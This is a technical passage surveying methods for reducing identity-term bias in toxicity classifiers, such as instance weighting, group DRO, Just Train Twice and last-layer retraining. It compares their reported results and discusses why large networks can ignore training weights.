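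Suppose a quarter of the tweets in a collection are sexist, but 150 of the 200 tweets about women are. Weighting the sexist tweets about women by 0.33 and the others about women by 3 reduces the sexist share of tweets about women from 75% to 25%. If 60 of those sexist tweets and 2 of the others mention the cooking show, weighting reduces the sexist share of these 62 tweets only from 97% to 77%, so the model can still treat a mention of the show as strong evidence of sexism. Including the topic in *z* would fix this, but only if someone had labelled the topics.

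Weighting also requires that every kind of comment have some chance of being selected for the collection. If the collection has no harmless comments containing a certain term, there are none to weight more heavily, and only new text can help.

The other assumptions are less troubling. One is that identity does not predict toxicity, which is false of real conversation. Zhang and colleagues know this and describe an ideal world, but a website's comments come from the actual one. Another is that prejudice leaves the frequency of each group unchanged. This is also hard to believe, but an appendix to the paper shows that it matters less. Without that assumption, the weighted collection still has the right probability of toxicity for each text, and only the mix of texts is off. A flexible enough model with unlimited data would learn the same thing either way, but real models may not.

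Swapping identity terms needs stronger assumptions than weighting does. As Zhang and colleagues note, it requires that the rest of a text be equally likely with any identity term and that the correct label never depend on which group the text names. Weighting needs neither assumption because it doesn't create new sentences.

### Estimating the probabilities

To estimate *P*(*y* | *z*), Zhang and colleagues train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a comment's label from *z* alone. They use cross-prediction, splitting the collection into parts and predicting the labels in each part with a forest trained on the others. Otherwise, a forest could memorise rare combinations of terms. If only one comment had a certain set of terms and it was harmless, the forest would give such comments a probability close to 1 of being harmless, and the comment would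 get a weight of about 0.9 however skewed the labels of similar comments were.

For the tweets, *z* was the gendered words in the text. For the Wikipedia comments, it was the identity terms and the comment's length, which was included to match the length buckets that Dixon and colleagues had used for supplementation. For Civil Comments, it was the identities that crowd workers had marked and the comment's length.

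Adding length to *z* breaks the link between length and toxicity, because the weights make the label independent of everything in *z*. This removes the harmful rule that a short comment with "gay" is probably an insult, but it also removes a clue that would help on ordinary comments, since insults do tend to be short.

### Three comparisons with other treatments

Zhang and colleagues used the weights both to train models and to decide when a model was good enough. They trained a convolutional network on the Wikipedia comments and a small recurrent network on the other two collections. The figures are averages of ten runs, and those for the untreated and supplemented Wikipedia models come from Dixon and colleagues.

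| Collection | Treatment | AUC, ordinary texts | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | none | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| | swapping | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| | weighting | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Wikipedia | none | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| | supplementation | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| | weighting | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
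| Civil Comments | none | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| | supplementation | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| | weighting | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

On the tweets, swapping made the treatment of men and women more even than weighting did, and it lowered AUC on ordinary tweets less. On template sentences, weighting raised AUC and swapping lowered it. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the untreated model. All three models ranked a sexist template sentence above a harmless one only about two times in three, so none was good at the task itself. The collection was also small. Twitter had removed some of the tweets, and the researchers could retrieve only 12,097.

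They repeated the tweet experiment with debiased embeddings. The embeddings alone cut the FPED from 0.147 to 0.049, whereas they had raised it in the three networks that Park and colleagues tested. Adding weighting lowered the FPED to 0.007, the FNED to 0.024, and the AUC on ordinary tweets to 0.881. The two teams got opposite results from the same embeddings on tweets from the same source, which is a reason not to read much into small differences on this dataset.

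The Wikipedia result is the most useful one for a developer choosing between treatments. Weighting lowered the FPED by 35% and the FNED by 32%, compared with 29% and 16% for supplementation, and it needed no new text. If the FPED is spread over 50 terms, weighting cut the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate from about 15 percentage points to just under 10. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the two treatments was statistically significant, so it is safest to treat them as roughly equal.

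On Civil Comments, both treatments nearly eliminated the FPED. With weighting, the overall false positive rate on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, so the FPED could hardly exceed 0.15 even if all the remaining false positives involved the same term. This is an improvement, but the low FPED doesn't show that the remaining false positives were spread evenly across terms. The overall false negative rate also fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.1%, so the model did not simply lower all its scores. The FNED improved little for either treatment, and neither change was significant.

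Supplementing the training data worked far better for Zhang and colleagues than it had for Dixon and colleagues. The 15,249 texts they added came from Wikipedia talk pages rather than encyclopedia articles. This fits the suspicion that comments make better additions than articles, but the model and the collection also differed.

The paper also lists how often certain words occur in Civil Comments before and after weighting.

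| Word | In all comments | In toxic comments, before | In toxic comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.35% | 1.29% | 0.39% |
| muslim | 0.58% | 1.57% | 0.58% |
| white | 2.13% | 5.98% | 2.89% |
| american | 2.11% | 2.70% | 2.76% |
| old | 2.18% | 2.62% | 2.63% |
| blind | 0.28% | 0.51% | 0.55% |

The skew disappears almost entirely for "gay" and "muslim" but not at all for the last three words. This is probably because weighting corrects only for what is in *z*, which held the identities marked by crowd workers. These include religion and sexual orientation but not nationality or age. "Blind" often has nothing to do with disability ("blind faith"), so workers would not have marked most comments that contain it.

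### Weights from word pairs that predict the label

Developers can also calculate weights without listing any identity terms. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different task, in which a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" were in claims that the evidence refuted. A model that saw only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer.

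They give each example *i* a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive. For a phrase *j* and a label *c*, the bias is the weighted share of examples with the phrase that have the label:

*b*(*j*, *c*) = Σ (1 + αᵢ) over examples with phrase *j* and label *c* / Σ (1 + αᵢ) over all examples with phrase *j*

Before training, a program looks for the values of α that minimise

Σⱼ max over *c* of *b*(*j*, *c*) + λ‖α‖

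The sum is lowest when every phrase is equally common with every label. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. In the fact-checking data, which has three labels, the weighted share for "did not" fell from 83% to 35%. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on a balanced test set, built so that the wording of the claim does not reveal the label, and fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on ordinary test data. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) soon reported gains of 9.8 and 7.5 points on the balanced test set with two other training methods. Both use a second model, trained on the claims alone, to detect which examples can be solved with the shortcut.

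Mozafari and colleagues applied Schuster's weights to abusive tweets, using pairs of adjacent words as the phrases. One of their collections has 19,697 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither, and the other has 24,783 labelled hateful, offensive or neither. They fine-tuned BERT on each, with and without the weights, and ran the models on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media* gives the average probability the models assigned to each label in each dialect.

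| Label | African American English, before | Standard, before | Ratio | African American English, after | Standard, after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| racist | 4.9% | 0.5% | 10.6 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.7 |
| sexist | 16.2% | 5.5% | 2.9 | 23.5% | 9.2% | 2.6 |
| hateful | 5.8% | 2.6% | 2.2 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| offensive | 36.0% | 14.3% | 2.5 | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.8 |

All four ratios fell, though the weights use no information about dialect. This compares well with Iftimie and Zinn's attempt to balance the dialects directly, which raised the false positive rate for African American English. But the ratio for "sexist" is misleading, because the average probability rose in both dialects and the difference between them grew from 10.7 to 14.3 percentage points. Speakers of African American English would therefore be worse off with the weighted model.

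One explanation is that the objective pushes every phrase towards equal shares of all the labels, however common each label is overall. With three labels, the target for "sexist" is a third, but only 21% of that collection is sexist, so the weights tend to make sexist tweets count more. In the other collection, 77% of tweets are offensive, so the weights tend to make offensive tweets count less, and the probability of "offensive" fell in both dialects. Zhang and colleagues' weights avoid this problem because their target is each label's own share of the data.

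Nobody had labelled the 20,000 test tweets for abuse, so the ratios can't show how many of the differences were errors. The F1 score on ordinary test tweets fell from 81 to 78 on one collection and from 91 to 86 on the other. Mozafari and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining bias comes from BERT's pretraining, which the weights on the labelled tweets don't affect.

Word pairs can catch shortcuts nobody thought to list, such as the cooking show. But they also catch real signs of abuse, such as threats and insults. Those phrases predict a label too, so the method tries to stop them from predicting it.

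### A fixed extra weight for harmless comments

The simplest scheme multiplies the loss of every harmless comment that mentions an identity by the same constant. In *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) used a constant of 3 on Civil Comments. They combined it with a recurrent network that learns two tasks together, scoring toxicity and detecting which of nine identities a comment mentions. The toxicity task has a weight of 0.6 in the loss and the identity task 0.4. Only 405,130 comments had identity labels, so they trained another network to label the other 1.4 million.

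The same constant suits some groups much better than others. The table uses the paper's counts, which give lower toxic shares than Borkan and colleagues reported for the same collection. The last column shows the constant that would bring each group's toxic share to the overall 8%.

| Group mentioned | Toxic share | Toxic share with a constant of 3 | Constant needed for 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.7% | 7.6% | 2.8 |
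| gay or lesbian | 19.0% | 7.3% | 2.7 |
| female | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.2 |
| Christian | 5.6% | 1.9% | 0.7 |

A constant of 3 is close to right for comments about Black and gay people. Comments about Christians were already less toxic than average, so the same constant moves them further from the average and encourages the model to treat a mention of Christians as a sign that a comment is harmless.

The network's overall AUC was 0.971, compared with 0.970 for the best ordinary recurrent network. An average of the subgroup AUCs that gives more weight to the lowest-scoring groups rose from 0.933 to 0.941. For comments about gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people, the BPSN AUC rose by roughly 5% to 7%, which suggests fewer false positives. On 14 templates filled with six identity terms, the network never scored a harmless sentence above 0.40 or a toxic one below 0.80.

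It is unknown how much of this came from the weight, because Vaidya and colleagues never tested the weight and the second task separately. Adding the weight takes one line of code, so the experiment would be easy to run.

### When a few comments carry most of the weight

Weights can make training less stable. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about as precise an average:

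*n*(effective) = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The 868 comments with "gay" have an effective size of about 450. That is a real loss but a tolerable one.

Problems arise when *z* becomes more detailed. If a group contains 20 very short comments with "gay" and 19 of them are toxic, the one harmless comment gets a weight of 0.904/0.05, or about 18, and the toxic ones get 0.1 each. The group's effective size is only 1.2, so what the model learns about short comments with "gay" depends almost entirely on that one comment. If an annotator labelled it wrongly, the error counts about 18 times in the loss. The weight is also unstable, since one more harmless comment in the group would cut it from 18 to 9.5.

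Networks train on small random batches, which adds to the instability. In a batch of 32 where the other weights average 1, a comment with a weight of 18 accounts for 37% of the total weight. The model shifts sharply towards fitting that comment each time it appears, then drifts back between appearances.

Some toxic comments also get large weights. If only one in 200 comments with a given term is toxic, that comment gets a weight of 19. A random forest might even estimate a probability of zero for a combination that does occur, which would make the weight infinite.

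A developer can cap the weights, for example by reducing any weight above 10 to 10. Zhang and colleagues don't mention a cap, and Schuster's penalty on α has a similar but more gradual effect. In the example of 20 short comments, a cap of 10 leaves the weighted toxic share at 16%, above the 9.6% target, and raises the effective size only from 1.2 to 1.4. A cap therefore limits the harm from extreme weights but can't make up for missing comments. Merging the short comments with slightly longer ones, or adding new text, would help more.

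### The settings a developer has to choose

| Setting | Choice by Zhang and colleagues | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*(*y*) | The label's share in the collection | How high the scores are overall |
| Variables in *z* | Identity terms or labels, usually with length | Which links to the label disappear |
| Estimator of *P*(*y* \| *z*) | Random forest with cross-prediction | Whether the weights hit the target |
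| Cap on weights | None mentioned | Stability, at the price of some remaining skew |

*Q*(*y*) has a limited effect on bias because changing it multiplies every toxic comment's weight by one number and every non-toxic comment's weight by another, whatever groups they mention. In a model that fits the data well, raising *Q*(toxic) from 9.6% to 50% would add about 2.2 to the log-odds of every score, which a website could undo by raising its threshold.

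The choice of *z* matters most. A variable left out of *z* stays skewed, as "american" did, but each variable added splits the data further and produces larger weights. The classifier can also no longer use anything in *z* as evidence, so *z* should never include a swearword.

Errors in the estimator cause errors in the weights. If a forest estimated the toxic share for "gay" at 40% when the true share is 57.4%, the weights would be 1.51 for non-toxic examples and 0.24 for toxic ones, and the weighted toxic share would be 18%, nearly twice the target. Comparing word frequencies before and after weighting, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a quick way to find such errors before training the classifier.

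### Weights since 2025

Most newer methods adjust the weights automatically instead of using a fixed formula. According to *LiLAW* (2025), early methods set weights in advance from group and label, later ones changed them during training, and recent ones learn them together with the model. *LiLAW*'s own weights depend on the model's confidence about each example and use no group labels, but they still narrowed most of the differences it measured by sex, race and age. *IFFair* (2025) sets weights by estimating how much each training example affects how the model treats different groups, and reports a better balance of fairness and accuracy than earlier preprocessing methods on seven datasets.

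The old formula is still a moderately good baseline. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), it lowered performance in every scenario with a fixed training set and ranked second for fairness in 9 of 16 cases, though the improvements were small. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found a side effect in logistic regression. In a small group where the predicted event was more common than elsewhere, the share of positive predictions fell from 12.6% to 11.1%, a larger drop than in groups of equal size. Comments containing "gay" are also such a group if the predicted event is toxicity. Reweighting is meant to reduce positive predictions for these comments, but some of those no longer flagged may be real abuse.

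Researchers still use weights with language models, but not always the kind that would reduce unintended bias. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) fine-tuned models with weights based on label frequency. These weights make rare labels count more, but they are the same for toxic comments about gay people and about straight people, so they leave the link between identity and label in place.

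That link, or something like it, persists in some current models. When Wang and Song changed only the identity term in hateful templates, one of their four models changed its classification of 10.5% of the templates and another changed 0.9%. A developer who fine-tunes such a model could take identity into account when weighting training examples, if such weighting affects a network of that size at all.

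## Why large networks can ignore weights

Weighting and downsampling can produce different networks even when they give any fixed model the same expected loss. For example, keeping a random 39 of the 498 toxic Wikipedia comments containing "gay" gives the same expected loss as keeping all 498 with a weight of 0.078 each. Yet Hill and colleagues found that long training hurt performance on the worst group with weighting but not with downsampling. The difference probably comes from what training does after a network has fitted nearly every comment.

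### Four comments on a plane

Suppose four comments lie at the corners of a square, the harmless ones at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the toxic ones at (1, 1) and (1, −1). A linear model separates them with a vertical line at *x* = *b* and gives each comment log-odds of *a*(*x* − *b*). The steepness *a* is how fast the log-odds change with distance from the line. Each harmless comment has a weight of 10 and each toxic one a weight of 1.

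A comment on the correct side of the line, with log-odds of size *m*, has a cross-entropy of ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), which is close to e^(−*m*) when *m* is large. The total loss is therefore about

2 × [10e^(−*a*(1 + *b*)) + e^(−*a*(1 − *b*))]

For a given steepness, this is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives *b* = ln(10)/(2*a*). The table uses the full cross-entropy.

| Steepness *a* | Best position of the line, weight of 10 | Best position, equal weights |
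|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0 |

At first the weights push the line well towards the toxic comments. But once the line separates the two kinds of comment, a steeper score always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising the steepness *a* and the line drifts back to the middle. This middle line is the *max-margin boundary*, the one farthest from the nearest comments on either side. A weight of 1,000 only delays the drift, though the delay can be long because *a* grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

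Downsampling, unlike positive weights, can change where long training ends, because it deletes comments. Adding a fifth comment, a harmless one at (−0.5, 0), moves the max-margin boundary from 0 to 0.25, whether the comment's weight is 10 or 0.001. If the developer discards that comment, the boundary returns to 0.

The argument needs several conditions:

- The model can fit every training example.
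- Training continues long after it has done so.
- The loss shrinks exponentially as the model grows more confident, as cross-entropy does.
- Nothing keeps the model's parameters (its internal numbers) small. A strong penalty that held *a* at 2 would leave the line at 0.67.

### Do real networks behave like this?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested networks by giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. They began with 1,024 two-dimensional points whose classes a straight line could separate. After 10,000 passes through the data, a linear model and a small network each learned similar boundaries whatever the weights.

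The researchers then trained a convolutional network on 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The weights strongly affected its answers early on, but after 1,000 passes through the training data they had no clear relation to the share of test pictures it labelled as dogs. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of labels on average, and networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes over nine runs, which smooths out some disagreement. Still, changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the random start. Weights also had little effect when the researchers gave 5% of the training pictures the wrong label, because the network could memorise those too.

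Byrd and Lipton's experiment on text is the most relevant to toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of positive answers took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, so weights do affect an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. The size of the effect depends on when training stops, which is not part of the formula for the weights.

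An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored some of the effect of the weighting, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the explanation above, since dropout doesn't directly penalise large parameters. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained mathematically why the effect fades.

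### Why a larger network can do worse

A large network that ignores the weights could still learn the right rule, but it often learns the shortcut instead. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain why in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Their theory concerns linear models with enough parameters to fit all the training data. Such models favour solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible.

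Suppose a collection has 3,000 comments, and a shortcut such as the word "gay" gives the wrong label for 300 of them. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise those 300. A better rule that considers context might fail on 20% of all comments, because context is harder to read, and the model would have to memorise 600. The shortcut therefore requires less memorisation, and weighting the comments doesn't change either number. If the developer instead discards 2,400 of the comments that fit the shortcut, 600 remain. The shortcut still fails on 300 of these, but the better rule now fails on only 120, so it requires less memorisation.

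The researchers tested this on photographs of celebrities, in which few of the blond people are men. With examples weighted so that each combination of hair colour and sex counted equally, their smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the worst group. Networks large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. A large network did better than the small weighted one when it was trained on a downsampled set containing only 3.4% of the photographs. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, and its average error was 11.1%, compared with an average of 11.3% for the small network. These experiments used only images and simulated data, so they don't show how large the effect is for text.

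### Raising the weight of the worst group

Weights can also change during training. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) tries to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Take some examples from a group and compute their loss.
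2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), then rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model, with the loss multiplied by the group's new weight.

The step size η sets how quickly the group weights respond to differences in loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. If η is 0.1 and each group gets one update, the weights become 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same for 20 rounds, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88. As the model improves on the second group, the difference in losses shrinks and each update changes the weights less. An optional adjustment adds *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples, because networks overfit more on small groups. The developer has to choose both *C* and η, and every training example needs a group label.

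The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where contradictions often contain words like "never", so the model can use negation as a shortcut.

| Training | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits the data | standard | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| | group DRO | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Stopped early | standard | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| | group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Once the model has fitted all the training data, every group's loss is near zero, so there is no worst group left to correct. Early stopping made the method effective but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. A stronger L2 penalty, which had worked well on images, gave BERT similar or worse results. In a separate comparison that tuned the penalty and the stopping point, fixed weights that made the groups count equally also failed, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard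 training.

### A theory that covers changing weights

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves results for a class of methods that includes fixed weights and group DRO. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is standard training on the average loss. The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. Each training step adds some combination of the training examples to the parameters. If the examples are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly. Weights change the steps training takes to reach it, but not the final parameters. In an experiment with six images of handwritten digits, standard training, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters.

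A linear model trained with cross-entropy approaches the max-margin boundary, as in the four-comment example, provided the weights converge to positive values. The researchers extend parts of the theory to very wide networks, where they also find that an L2 penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting its training data.

BERT isn't linear, and three passes isn't very long training, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. Zhai and colleagues are still pessimistic, citing studies in which these methods rarely beat standard training in real applications, even with early stopping. The MultiNLI result is a clear exception. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) also proves that suitable weights can tighten a bound on the error in selected regions of the data. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because it concerns statistical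 error and not the solution that long training approaches.

As one remedy, Zhai and colleagues discuss a loss that shrinks more slowly. If the loss in the four-comment example were 1/*m* instead of e^(−*m*), the best position for the line would be 0.52 at every steepness, so the weight of 10 would keep its effect.

### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs to know which identities each training comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a first model's mistakes as a guide:

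1. Train a model in the standard way for a small number of passes, *T*.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Repeat those examples λ times in the data and train a new model.

The researchers hope that a briefly trained model will rely on shortcuts, so that it misclassifies the examples where those shortcuts fail. On Civil Comments, the best settings were *T* = 2 and λ = 6. The researchers chose them using a validation set that did have group labels, so the method reduces labelling work but still requires some.

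Worst-group accuracy for BERT rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, and average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.1%. The method repeated the first model's mistakes, but few of these were harmless comments about minorities. Toxic comments about each of eight identities were about 8.5 times as common among the mistakes as in the whole training set, while harmless comments about them were less than a tenth as common. The mistakes included 97% of the toxic comments about Christians. The first model must have labelled almost everything non-toxic.

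In effect, the method made toxic comments count about six times as much, raising their share of the training data from 11% to just over 40%. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels works about as well as group DRO on this collection. The standard model did worst on toxic comments about Christians, so much of the gain in worst-group accuracy probably came from catching more abuse. Repeating toxic comments is the wrong correction for someone who wants fewer false positives on sentences like "I am a gay man", and it may make the problem worse.

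### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train two models in alternation. The *learner* does the classification task. The *adversary* sees each example and its label and gives it a number *f* between 0 and 1, which determines the weight:

*w*ᵢ = 1 + *n* × *f*ᵢ / Σ*f*

Here *n* is the number of examples. The learner adjusts to lower the weighted loss, and the adversary to raise it. If the adversary gives four examples the numbers 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The 1 in the formula ensures that every example still counts toward the loss.

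The main setting is the adversary's complexity. A complex adversary could single out individual mislabeled examples, while a simple one can only raise the weight of broad regions where the learner makes mistakes. The learner in these experiments had two layers of 64 and 32 units, and a linear adversary worked best.

The paper reports no results for the method on text. On census data, where the task was to predict income, the AUC for the worst-off group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 and the overall AUC from 0.898 to 0.907. On data about reoffending, where the labels are known to be unreliable, the worst-off group's AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.658. The census results are weak evidence that the method would help a toxicity classifier, because toxicity labels are also noisy and an adversary for comments would need some numerical representation of the text.

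### Simple balancing against the newer methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with group DRO and Just Train Twice, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset. They reported only worst-group accuracy, so the average accuracies in the table come from separate experiments by Liu and colleagues. All the figures are for BERT.

| Method | Group labels for training | Civil Comments, average (Liu) | Civil Comments, worst group (Liu) | Civil Comments, worst group (Idrissi) | MultiNLI, worst group (Idrissi) |
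|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 92.6% | 57.4% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 91.1% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Oversampling, equal labels | no | – | – | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.9% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |
| Downsampling, equal cells | yes | – | – | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Oversampling, equal cells | yes | – | – | 72.0% | 69.6% |

On Civil Comments, the more complicated methods did no better than simple balancing. Just Train Twice did no better than oversampling toxic comments, as the make-up of its repeated examples would suggest. Group DRO scored slightly lower than both ways of making the cells equal, though these differences are close to the variation between runs.

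About 88.7% of the training comments in this collection are non-toxic, so on a test set with the same mix, a model that never flagged anything would almost match group DRO's average accuracy of 88.9%. The two would still differ in worst-group accuracy, but group DRO's loss of 3.7 points in average accuracy is large when standard training is only about 4 points more accurate than a model that flags nothing.

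MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO more than 8 points ahead. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because negation words occur in only a small part of the data. Equalizing the cells discards or neglects many useful examples to remove a fairly mild shortcut, while group DRO can apply a smaller correction. Identity mentions are much more common in Civil Comments, but a single rare term such as "gay" might be closer to the MultiNLI case. Neither team tested individual terms this way.

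### Stopping early or retraining the last layer

Early stopping has the best supporting evidence on text. Idrissi and colleagues point out that it also makes oversampling behave somewhat like downsampling. At the sampling rates worked out earlier, three passes through Civil Comments would show the model about 74% of the comments in the largest cell, but each comment in the smallest cell about 16 times.

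Only part of the 12-point drop for oversampling without early stopping or strong penalties is due to the weights losing their effect. Group DRO lost 10.3 points, but standard training, which uses no weights, also lost 9.4. Longer training harms small groups in other ways, probably through overfitting.

Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks often learn the right features even when their answers depend on a shortcut. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95% of the birds had a matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on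 the background.

Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, therefore retrains only the last layer, as Hill and colleagues later did with BERT, using a small set with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results when the network had not already been trained on this set. This fits the argument about separable data. A network that has memorised its training comments can already separate them, so rebalancing them changes little. It still makes mistakes on new comments, and a last layer that can't fit them all has to trade errors in one group against errors in another, so the balance of the set matters again.

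It is hard to find enough new comments containing a rare term. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) instead divides the existing training data, using one part to train the network and the other to retrain its last layer. The only setting is the size of each part, and the method compared well with group DRO and Just Train Twice on image and text benchmarks. But splitting the roughly 370 harmless Wikipedia comments containing "gay" in half would leave only about 185 for each stage.

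Retraining the last layer doesn't always remove the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data and found that it could improve the worst group's accuracy, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Hill and colleagues got more encouraging results for text on Civil Comments.

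Matton and colleagues' experiment with biographies of attorneys and paralegals showed that much larger language models also respond to balanced data. However, the experiment used rewritten biographies, which changed the examples themselves, so the result doesn't show whether weights alone would have had the same effect.

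## Choosing the settings and explaining the loss of accuracy

Training any network requires choosing a learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), a number of passes through the data and often an L2 penalty. Each rebalancing method adds its own settings.

| Method | Settings it adds |
|---|---|
| Data supplementation | Term list, target toxic share, length buckets, source of the new texts |
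| Swapping gendered words | Word pairs, treatment of names, adding copies or replacing texts |
| Swapping among many groups | Term list, copies per text, whether to swap toxic texts, filter for bad swaps |
| Logit pairing | Penalty weight λ, choice of pairs |
| Resampling | Balancing target, sampling ratio, definition of the groups |
| Instance weighting | Variables in *z*, target toxic share, estimator, cap on the weights |
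| Group DRO | Step size η, adjustment *C* |
| Just Train Twice | Passes for the first model, number of repeats |
| Adversarial reweighting | Complexity of the adversary |
| Last-layer retraining | Size and balance of the separate set |

A developer can choose word lists, target shares and fixed weights by counting comments and reading samples. Penalties, step sizes and stopping points need trial runs, in which the developer trains several versions of the model and keeps one. How the developer chooses that version can matter more than which method they use.

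### Choosing by average accuracy

Developers usually keep the version that is most accurate on a validation set, which consists of labelled comments held back from training. Those comments usually have the same skew as the training data, so choosing by accuracy tends to result in a version in which rebalancing had little effect.

Idrissi and colleagues measured the loss of worst-group accuracy on their two text and two image datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over all four. The last column is calculated from the losses they report.

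| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Oversampling, equal labels | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Downsampling, equal labels | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Oversampling, equal cells | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Downsampling, equal cells | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

An untreated network chosen for its accuracy on its worst group did better than any treated network chosen for its average accuracy. A developer with time for only one change should probably change the selection rule.

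That rule requires group labels for the validation set. For toxicity, searching for identity terms provides rough labels without manual annotation. Template sentences can also help, unless every version of the classifier classifies nearly all of them correctly.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) avoids the need for group labels by sorting the validation examples by their true label and by the prediction of a deliberately biased classifier. With two labels, this makes four cells, and the selection score is either the average accuracy across the cells or the lowest accuracy in any cell. Accuracy on harmless comments that the biased classifier flags would make up a quarter of the average score, however few such comments there are. In toxicity data, that cell would also contain friendly swearing and other harmless text that the classifier flags for reasons unrelated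 to identity, so a better score wouldn't prove that the bias against identity terms had shrunk.

### Different rules, different winners

Even with group labels, a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) predicted occupations from biographies using four methods that try to remove demographic information from a network's internal representation of a text. They compared the methods under seven selection rules, and each method performed best under at least one rule.

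One of them, INLP, repeatedly finds the part of the representation that predicts the group and deletes it. It was the best method when the rule was to keep the most accurate version, but the worst by a wide margin when the rule was to keep the fairest. Under the second rule, its distance from perfect accuracy and fairness was 70.2, compared with 39.9 for the best method. Each deletion improves fairness but lowers accuracy somewhat, so choosing the version only by fairness favors more deletions, even as accuracy falls.

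Choosing weights by the gap alone can also lower accuracy. When Eshuijs and colleagues replaced their equal opportunity weights with weights that made every combination of occupation and gender count equally, the gap shrank by only 1 point, but accuracy fell by 8 points, to 72.1%.

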